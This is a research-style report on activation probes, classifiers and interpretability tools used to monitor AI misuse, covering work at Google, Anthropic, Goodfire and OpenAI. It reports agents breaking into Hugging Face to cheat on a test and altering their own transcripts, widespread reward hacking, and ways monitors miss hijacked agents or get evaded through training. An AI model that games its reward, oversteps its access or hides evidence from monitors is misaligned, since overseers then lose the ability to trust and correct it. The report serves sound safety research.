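The researchers chose test sets that differed from the training data. The harmless ones included about 33,000 ordinary coding prompts, security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and coding requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The attacks included short requests that security experts selected and labelled, conversations that turned malicious step by step, and harmful requests placed at the start, in the middle or at the end of a long body of code. Only 436 long attacks remained after the researchers removed those that overlapped with the training data, so the figures for long attacks come from a fairly small sample.

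| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns | Weighted error, all test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
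| Rolling-average attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe with long training texts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless. On this measure, the rolling-average probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash but did not beat it. The researchers state elsewhere that one variant of this probe outperformed every language model they tested, but that does not fit their main results, where the variant had an error of 2.50%.

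The ranking also depends on the weight given to missed attacks. The team first gave them a fifth of their final weight, and under that measure the rolling-average probe did better than Flash, at 0.88% against 1.32%. They increased the weight because the first choice led to probes that missed far too many attacks. A company that worries more about missed attacks would therefore have more reason to pay for the language model.

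Google's researchers also combined the probe with a language-model classifier. The system accepts the probe's verdict when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the best setting, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars overlapped, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Neither probes nor language-model classifiers reliably stop attackers who adapt their prompts to get past them.

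Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the successful deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They thank another Google group, Gemini Introspection, for adding the probes to the product. They do not say which of the designs went live, and their error rates come from test sets, not from the live service. The deployment is still strong evidence that the method is useful in practice, since Google could have done nothing or taken the simpler option of relying on language models.

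### Anthropic's classifiers and the cost of two stages

Anthropic's classifiers screen for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. According to its post for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this protection required 23.7% more computation and led to 0.38% more refusals of harmless requests.

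In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a system whose first stage is a linear probe. They published in the same month as the Google team. Unlike Google's, their probe uses activations from every layer instead of one, and it scores Claude's answer token by token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

Training a probe to score unfinished answers is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may turn harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening. The Anthropic team weighted each token's error by e to the power of its current score, so that tokens already scored as harmless hardly counted. A token that scores 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one that scores −4. They also averaged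 scores over 16 tokens during training so that a single stray token could not cause an alarm, which is much like Google's solution for long prompts.

Human testers made about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, and the probe let roughly 1.4% through. It did almost as well as a classifier made from a whole language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The scores of two language-model classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the Haiku classifier's, and combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. McKenzie and colleagues had found the same pattern on Llama.

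In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The final score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is −0.25, so the classifier can reverse the probe's verdict.

The cost of any such system is easy to work out. If the probe costs p per token, the larger model costs m, and the probe passes on a share s of the traffic, the average cost per token is

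p + s × m

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. If the probe passes 5.5% of inputs on to the small model, the two together average about 0.44 billion operations per token, about one-eighteenth of what running the small model on everything would take. The probe accounts for less than a thousandth of that total, so making it ten times as large would add less than 1%, while halving the share of inputs it passes on would roughly halve the total.

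The same calculation shows how much the probe reduced the cost of a two-stage cascade. Anthropic had already built a cascade with a language model as its first stage. That model cost a third as much to run as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of a full second-stage check. With the probe it is 0.055, about an eighth as much, which matches the saving Anthropic reports. The calculation assumes that the exchanges passed on are of average length, which is probably not true of Google's figures. Google's best setting sent 8% of requests to Flash according to one passage of its paper and about 3% according to another. Either share would bring the cost down to a fiftieth only if those requests were shorter than average.

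Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the classifiers score traffic without affecting users. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic presents as an 87% drop from the first generation. The drop was not due to the probe, since the cascade without a probe refused even less production traffic, 0.036%. The probe cut the added computation to about 1%.

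Security also improved. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the first-generation system. The systems guarded different Claude models and the company changed the testers' rewards over time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the probe.

### Better generalisation and usable alarms

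Two papers from late 2026 address problems that the companies' results left open. One problem is building a probe that detects kinds of attack absent from its training data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tests a change that adds little computation. After the user's message, the system adds a short instruction that asks the model to classify the message. The probe reads the activations at the end of that instruction, and the system then discards the added text so that the answer to the user stays the same.

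The two researchers, at Zenity, trained probes for three open-weight model families on 13 datasets, leaving out one dataset each time and testing on it. The instruction raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but by only 0.6 for Qwen, whose probes were already close to the maximum. On Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" raised AUROC about as much as asking it to sort them into malicious and harmless. Naming the real classes did help at very low false-alarm rates. Adding an irrelevant fact about the ocean did nothing for Llama.

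This result suggests that asking a model to classify makes its activations easier to separate. That is a modest finding about how models work, and it does not show that the probe detects harmfulness itself. The experiment also included pooling designs from the Gemini paper, and with these, adding an instruction gave better results than using none in 110 of 120 comparisons.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud asks when a probe's score can justify interrupting a user or an AI agent. On the high-stakes data from the 2025 study, a monitor that combined activations and text reached an AUROC of 0.957, but it detected only 64% and 74% of the high-stakes cases at thresholds meant to allow false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. On a test in which hidden instructions try to hijack an AI agent, one activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92 but, at the 5% setting,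 caught none of the 38 cases in which the hijacking succeeded at least once.

Part of the trouble is that researchers usually measure false alarms per example, while an agent may give the monitor many chances to raise one during a single task. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Another part is that setting a threshold takes separate data. To be 95% sure that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%, a company needs at least 59 independent harmless cases that it did not use for training, and they must resemble the cases in actual use. In the hijacking test, two monitors with thresholds meant for 10% false alarms produced 19% and 20%.

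These results weaken the case for probes as stand-alone alarms more than the case for two-stage systems. If a false alarm only triggers a second check, a badly chosen threshold costs money but does not interrupt anyone. However, attacks that the probe scores as clearly harmless never reach the second stage, so a company still needs to know how many attacks the probe misses.

### Probes under the four tests

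The probe designs can be used outside Gemini. David and Fomin used Google's pooling methods on models from several developers, and Kramár and colleagues tested their designs on Gemma 2, an open-weight model, with 12 public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news topics. Their best probes had a median AUROC of about 0.975, compared with 0.944 for a plain linear classifier from earlier work. The designs ranked differently than they had on Gemini, however. The ordinary attention probe, which had failed on long cyberattack prompts, was among the best on these datasets because the test texts resembled the training texts. A company that wants to use the method therefore has to repeat the comparison on its own data.

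The rest of a working monitor is specific to one model and one firm. Google's training data includes traffic from its own products and prompts that its experts labelled, and its thresholds reflect its own view of how bad a false alarm is. The trained probe works only on the activations of the Gemini model it was trained on. In Tassey's terms, the probe designs are close to generic technology, while the data, thresholds and trained probe are the proprietary application. Shared test sets, which he would call infratechnology, are the least developed part, since each company measured its errors on prompts that nobody else has.

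The strongest point in favour of activation probes as a shared base is that research teams reuse each other's work. Google's team took the rolling average from McKenzie and colleagues and compared its designs with a probe that Anthropic researchers had proposed in 2025. Anthropic's team describes its training method as closely related to another of the probe designs in the high-stakes study. Each company built its own system for a different kind of misuse, but both drew on the same published work and contributed to it. The two tools do much the same job, though, and the case would be stronger if the same work had also led to a different kind of safety tool.

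The order of events mostly fits Tassey's account, because academic work came first, then public tests of monitors that need little compute, and then products from large companies. Some knowledge also flowed the other way, as Kline and Rosenberg would expect. Google had difficulty with long prompts and developed new designs in response, which outsiders then studied on other models. The two companies paid for much of this general research and published it, which weakens the simplest form of the argument that companies underinvest in such research.

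Probes are clearly needed to keep computation low, but it is less clear that they are needed for accuracy. A language model alone can detect misuse about as well as a probe or better, but nothing else in these comparisons screens all the traffic with so little computation. Anthropic gives interpretability research some of the credit, calling its probes "a technique that builds on our interpretability research". The method came from people who were trying to understand neural networks, but none of the probes' builders needed a theory of how a model represents an attack. They used a general method from the field and the observation that activations contain readable information, and found the rest by experiment.

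Anyone can read the designs, including *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which appears in the proceedings of the International Conference on Learning Representations for 2026. McKenzie and colleagues released code and data that outsiders can use to train a probe on any suitable open-weight model. Outsiders cannot train probes on Gemini or Claude, or check the error rates that Google and Anthropic report.

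## Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools

Google and Anthropic fitted their probes to their own models. Goodfire, a San Francisco company, sells interpretability software and services, and mostly works on models that other organisations trained. Such a business can survive only if interpretability methods work outside the laboratories that invented them and enough customers want the results.

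Eric Ho, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath lead Goodfire, which was founded in 2024, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. McGrath also co-wrote the biochemistry memo. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

### Funding and investors

Goodfire announced its first funding round, of $7 million, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. In April 2025 it raised another $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. B Capital led that round, and the new investors included Salesforce Ventures and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. These figures come from the text of Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire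 Scores $125 Million* (2026), although its headline gives the amount raised as $125 million. The three rounds total $207 million.

Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire's 2025 round, or 2% of the total, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese article relaying a report by the technology news site The Information. It was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability, which reverse-engineers a network's internal mechanisms, one of the best bets for making AI models understandable.

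Anthropic's $1 million stake is too small to have much effect on its finances. It makes more sense as a way to stay in touch with outside researchers, which is one of Rosenberg's reasons for companies to do basic research. The other investors presumably want a profit. Their investment weakens the simplest prediction of underinvestment, but it doesn't show how much of Goodfire's spending goes to general research and how much to products it can keep to itself.

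### Ember, an interface built on sparse autoencoders

Goodfire released its first main product, Ember, in December 2024. Ember was an interface that let programmers use two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, and see or change some of their internal states. Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the models' activations and offered the resulting features as controls. A customer could send in a text, see which features were active, and turn one up or down to steer the model's answer. The right feature was hard to find among so many, so another function chose features and their strengths based on a short written request.

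The product drew heavily on others' published work. Meta supplied the models, and Anthropic had shown in its 2023 study *Towards Monosemanticity* that an SAE could extract readable features from a very small language model. Goodfire also gained knowledge by hiring researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it says that its team helped to pioneer SAEs and wrote three of the field's most cited papers. This fits Tassey's point that much generic technology is in people's heads, since a company could read the same papers and still lack the experience to train a good SAE on a model with 70 billion parameters.

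Goodfire built quite different demonstrations on this one interface. One strengthened the model's refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. This resembles the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had described earlier that year. Goodfire tested the defence on StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak prompts, and claimed large gains in robustness without reducing speed or quality. Another demonstration sorted financial texts by sentiment with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, that used only three features, including "partial ownership stakes" and "business expansion". Its 75% accuracy was modest, and the demonstration mainly showed how little input such a classifier could work with.

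Ember's early users included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Haize Labs, which looks for ways to make models fail. Goodfire promised to publish the SAEs themselves within weeks. It removed features linked to dangerous content and malicious behaviour from the product, and asked safety researchers to apply for access to them. The precaution is understandable, since customers could otherwise have turned those features up, but safety researchers are also most likely to need these features. Goodfire therefore decided who could do some of the most relevant work on Ember.

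### From Ember to Silico

One of the first uses of Goodfire's tools in a live product was at Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer that wanted to keep its AI agents from passing customers' personal information to outside suppliers. Rakuten could not use real customer data for training, so Goodfire had to train detectors on artificial messages and hope they would work on real ones. The two companies report in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* that probes built on SAE features carried over to real messages much better than other probes did. The SAE probes also performed about as well as language models doing the same job, at far lower cost.

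On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire staff discussed why classifiers trained directly on activations sometimes beat classifiers trained on SAE features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information. SAEs may have done well at Rakuten because of its restriction on training data. A detector trained on artificial examples can learn quirks of those examples, and a limited set of readable features might leave it fewer quirks to learn.

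Goodfire also had to make the methods work on much larger models. Anthropic's 2023 study used a model with one layer and 512 neurons, whereas the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. At 100 tokens a second, the job would have taken nearly a year.

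Goodfire's engineers modified SGLang, an open-source program that runs large models efficiently. SGLang gains speed by batching texts from unrelated requests and cutting long texts into pieces, so the activations come out mixed together. Goodfire's version copies them to a spare area of the processor's memory, moves them to the main memory in the background, and then matches each one to its token and text. It handles 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight processors, so ten such machines can process 3 billion tokens in about six hours. Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's written reasoning while it worked on a problem.

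The engineering took considerable effort, but it relied on a published method, a free program and a model that anyone can download. The post explains the main design decisions in enough detail to help another team. This is close to the arrangement Tassey would expect, in which a general method is public and a firm does the work of applying it.

Silico, released in April 2026, packages such work for customers. Will Douglas Heaven described it in MIT Technology Review as a tool for looking inside a model and adjusting its parameters during training, according to the summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur. Customers give it a research goal, and an AI agent plans the experiments, runs them on many machines and returns the results for them to inspect. The agent can use probes, SAEs, experiments that test causes, and data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to its training examples.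 Customers can apply Silico to their own language models and to models for biology, robotics and images. It costs $1,000 a month, according to the title of The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Balsam, *Thinking in Silico*.

SAE features were the core of Ember, but SAEs are one of several tools in Silico. In the interview, Balsam says he thinks concepts occupy nested regions, with the days of the week, for example, inside a wider region for calendar time. He rejects the simpler picture in which concepts are unrelated and each has its own direction. He maintains that simple linear methods can still read features out, which is the only assumption a probe needs.

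### A probe for reward hacking

Goodfire's most prominent safety study followed an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents were taking a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a way to cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. A developer rewards a model during training for completing a task, and the model finds a shortcut, such as copying the answer key or tampering with the grader, that earns the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

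Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking*, published on 17 September 2026, first measured how common reward hacking is. The researchers ran Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, three of the most capable open-weight models, on three common benchmarks for AI agents. They found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), depending on the model and benchmark.

Those rates would be lower under a stricter definition of cheating. Goodfire's examples include a model that recognises it is being evaluated, one that reasons about hidden tests, and one that reproduces a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem itself. The last is plainly cheating, but reasoning about hidden tests may just be careful programming. The study also doesn't show that the same models cheat as often in ordinary use.

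The researchers then looked for a sign of cheating in the activations. They wrote simple artificial code examples and used the difference in means, the method MacDiarmid's team had applied to a planted fault in 2024. Whoever writes the examples decides what counts as cheating. Suppose a toy model's activations average [0.6, 0.3, 0.5] on code that cheats and [0.2, 0.3, 0.4] on honest code. Subtracting the honest average from the cheating average gives the direction [0.4, 0, 0.1]. The second number is 0 because both averages have 0.3 there.

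The real direction might have captured an accidental feature of the artificial code, so the team searched ordinary internet text for the passages that most activated it. One described computer makers tuning their machines to do well on speed tests. Another described an image program that hid information in its output to recover later. Both passages are about gaming a measure, though neither looks like the training examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents a general concept.

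It is weaker evidence for the title's claim. The direction responds to text about someone else cheating, so a strong signal during a task might mean the model is thinking about cheating, perhaps to avoid it. A monitor must distinguish a model that exploits a flaw in a test from one that reports the flaw to its developer.

Goodfire reports that its probes detect reward hacking well, including on data unlike their training examples, and find cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. The second result matters most for the test of dependence, because written reasoning is the obvious alternative source of evidence. Models do not always write down what influences their answers, and some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to alter their own transcripts. Reading transcripts with a second model can also take a lot of compute. Anthropic had to search 481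 million transcripts when it investigated its own security incidents. If each were only 2,000 tokens long, a second model would have to read nearly a trillion tokens.

A developer could use such a probe to pause a training run, or to find and repair tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. It could also use the probe's score as part of the reward. On 5 November Goodfire published a paper about using the score this way, which Harry Booth described for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. The researchers gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. Under ordinary training the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire says that training with signals from inside the model sharply reduces the tendency to cheat. So far it has tried the technique only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest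 systems.

Training against a probe has a risk that monitoring does not, because the model earns more reward either by not cheating or by cheating in a way the probe cannot detect. A low score after training could mean either, so the developer would need a separate check that was not used in training. Thomas Fel, one of the paper's authors, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly. That would make the probes more accurate but might not make them harder to evade.

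### Monitors for Kimi K3

In October 2026 Goodfire began selling monitors through Baseten, which runs AI models on its servers for other businesses. A host like Baseten can read the activations of any open-weight model it runs, so it can add a probe without the developer's help. According to Goodfire figures reported by TechCrunch, the monitor for Kimi K3 catches 93% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless ones. Other reports give 94% and 8.7%. Goodfire puts the cost at about $185 per million exchanges, compared with $5,420 and about $200,000 for outside monitors.

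A business that installs the monitor needs to know how many of its alarms will be real. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are malicious. The monitor would catch 93 of them and also flag 5.5% of the harmless sessions, or about 55,000, so about one flagged session in 590 would be malicious. Checking each flagged session for one minute would take an employee more than 900 hours. At the 8.7% rate, the monitor would flag about 87,000 harmless sessions.

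The result depends heavily on who uses the service. If one session in a hundred were malicious, the monitor would catch 9,300 malicious sessions and flag about 54,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in seven would be real. A public chatbot probably has a far lower rate of abuse, while a host that has already singled out suspicious accounts could have a higher one.

The monitor therefore makes more sense as the first stage of a two-stage system like Google's or Anthropic's. If it passed every flagged session to the $5,420 monitor, and flagged sessions were of average length, the two together would cost about 185 + 0.055 × 5,420 = $483 per million exchanges, less than a tenth of what the second monitor costs alone. With the $200,000 monitor as the second stage, the total would be about $11,200. Goodfire's flag rate is reasonable for a first stage, since Anthropic's probe also passes on about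 5.5% of traffic. The system would still miss the seven malicious sessions that the first stage doesn't flag.

McKenzie and colleagues estimated that their probes needed about a million times less computation than monitors built on medium-sized language models. Goodfire's cost advantage is much smaller, about 29-fold over the cheaper alternative and 1,100-fold over the more expensive one. The comparisons involve different monitors, but the gap suggests that arithmetic on activations accounts for little of the $185. The rest presumably covers collecting examples, setting thresholds and running the service, which no published design supplies.

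Goodfire chose both the test and the competitors, and as a seller it has an interest in the result. An independent group could check Goodfire's figures more easily than Google's because Kimi K3 is open, but it would still need either Goodfire's monitor or test sessions.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

Probing a closed model requires its owner's permission. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for a first phase with Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of AI agents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super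 Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

The terms differ a good deal among the four. The table draws on the announcements that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on Substack as thezvi, quotes at length.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers; a team of six for four months |
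| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers; about six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027 |
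| Goodfire | Monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to correct it | Internal models and systems, including signals from inside models during training |

Goodfire's task is the only one of the four that centres on model internals. Its researchers will use its own platform to look for known risks and odd behaviour during training, which Goodfire calls model forensics. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Goodfire says it will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on.

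Apollo agreed to more detailed rules about publication. It will write two public reports that include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something in conversation with an employee, it can publish it only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

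These rules improve on some earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version of the model without some of its safeguards and could read its raw reasoning, which made the evaluation possible. In return, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR published it.

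Critics nevertheless think that the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She argues that employees help outsiders notice what they have missed. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack messages.

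OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. But three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers, who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, said the new structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, described outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access that Altman's promise should already have covered.

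The investigation these researchers had worked on also shows the drawbacks of short visits. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or hard to understand. Mother Jones also calls Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four, because the company promises "deep access" without defining it.

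thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He thinks that Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, and he is right that it differs from the others. An auditor reports to people outside the company, whereas Goodfire reports mainly to the team that trains the model. That may well be the more useful job, because a fault that engineers find during training is easier to fix. It does little to reassure the public, however, and OpenAI's use of the word "assessor" for both roles obscures the difference.

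Goodfire's independence is also a concern. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* applies the point to Accenture, a consulting firm that is both Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and its business partner. Goodfire sells tools to AI developers, so under that rule it might have to choose between selling to OpenAI and assessing it. A competitor of OpenAI also owns a small stake in Goodfire.

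### The takeover talks

On the day of the announcement, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire outright. According to the summary of the article, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. ITHome relays the details, which come from unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. A senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. They did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

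Sam Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Cammarata wrote an essay on how readable individual neurons are. It impressed some OpenAI staff far more than it impressed interpretability specialists, according to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*.

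If the report is accurate, a large developer with its own interpretability researchers was prepared to pay billions for outside expertise after a serious failure, which suggests that it expected the expertise to work on its own models. The offer does not prove that the methods work, because a company in a crisis may overpay. But the reported reason for staying independent implies something like a shared base, since selling to several developers makes sense only if much of the same technology is useful to all of them.

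### A shared base with private access

Goodfire does well on separability and reuse. It took a method that Anthropic had published and applied it to models from Meta and several Chinese developers. The same toolkit has led to a privacy filter, a jailbreak defence, misuse monitors and a training method. These are more varied than the probes at Google and Anthropic, which all detect misuse.

Some of Goodfire's customers work outside AI safety. Goodfire and the company Prima Mente studied a model of chemical marks on DNA, and Goodfire reports finding a new class of biological signs of Alzheimer's disease, which still needs medical confirmation. The non-profit Arc Institute used Goodfire's tools on its DNA model, Evo 2. Money from biology can help pay for safety methods, as Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model would suggest. Investors may count on this, since safety tools alone might not justify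 Goodfire's valuation of $1.25 billion.

The evidence on dependence is weaker because nearly all of the comparisons are Goodfire's own. Goodfire found that probes cost much less than language models, as Google and Anthropic also did. It also claims that its probes catch cheating that written reasoning does not reveal. If independent researchers confirmed this, it would matter more than the savings, because a cheaper language model could not eventually replace the probes.

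Goodfire's studies of open-weight models use material that anyone can download, and it has also worked with Ai2, a non-profit that publishes its models and training data. Outsiders with enough hardware can repeat this research, and competitors can build on it. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI will be less open, because it will use activations that competitors, universities and regulators cannot see. OpenAI will get the findings first, and others will learn only what the agreement allows.

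How much the public loses by this depends on universality. If separately trained models represent cheating in much the same way, researchers can learn most of what they need from Kimi K3, and Goodfire's privileged access is mainly a convenience for OpenAI. If models share only similar algorithms, researchers have to study a closed model directly to learn its details. Goodfire's access is then more valuable to the company, while its findings are less useful to everyone else.

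Arrow's problem of selling knowledge gives Goodfire a reason to keep publishing. Customers can judge its method from a study of open models, then pay Goodfire to fit the method to their own models. A company that sells to several developers also has an incentive to apply general lessons from one to the others, as far as confidentiality allows. But selling to developers discourages Goodfire from publishing anything that would embarrass a customer. Apollo has written permission to report unfavourable findings about OpenAI. If Goodfire made a similar public commitment, it would be easier to tell whether its silence about a model means it found nothing wrong.

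## Sparse autoencoders and the comparison with simpler methods

Goodfire built its first product, Ember, on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but its current product uses them as one tool among several. In the meantime, several groups compared SAEs with simpler methods and found that the simpler methods usually worked as well or better. Researchers developed SAEs as a general way to read models and looked for practical uses afterwards, so the comparisons test whether general knowledge of model internals leads to better safety tools.

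### Superposition

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neuron can respond to many unrelated things because a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own, so it represents features as combinations of neurons and each neuron takes part in many combinations. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues think there is ample evidence for this.

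Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Each concept is an arrow of length 1 on a flat sheet, 72° from the next. When only concept 1 is present, the activations point along its arrow. They measure 1 along that arrow, 0.31 (cos 72°) along the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 along the other two, so a threshold of 0.5 picks out the right concept.

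The scheme fails when certain concepts appear together. The arrows for concepts 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along concept 2, so the threshold detects concept 2 and misses the two that are present. If each concept independently appears in 1% of texts, two or more coincide in only about one text in 1,000, so the model can represent three extra concepts with rare errors. If each appears in 30% of texts, two or more coincide in 47% and the scheme is useless. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. Real models also have far more room for concepts than this example, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

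### How training produces a dictionary

An SAE uses this rarity to work backwards from mixed activations to the concepts behind them. It first computes a strength for every item in its dictionary,

z = ReLU(Wh + b),

where h is the activation vector, training sets the numbers in W and b, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. It then multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get the rebuilt activations ĥ. Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary to minimise the loss, the same sum of rebuilding error and penalty as before:

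‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

An item stays active only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without the penalty, the SAE could use hundreds of items for every text, and the result would be no easier to read than the activations themselves.

In the earlier toy model, the kitten text scored 0.70 on the cat direction, whose squared length is 0.7625. If the cat item is the only one available, the strength with the lowest loss is (0.70 − λ/2) / 0.7625. That gives 0.92 when λ is 0 and 0.66 when λ is 0.4, and the strength reaches 0 when λ is 1.4. So the penalty that removes irrelevant items also makes the relevant one look weaker than it is.

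Some newer SAEs therefore penalise the number of active items instead of their total strength. But this penalty is the same for two items each active on 10% of tokens as for one active on 20% and one that is never active. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that the items active on very many tokens often had no clear meaning. They added a penalty on the square of each item's frequency, which in this example totals 0.04 for the uneven pair and 0.02 for the even one. This removed most of these items and made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate.

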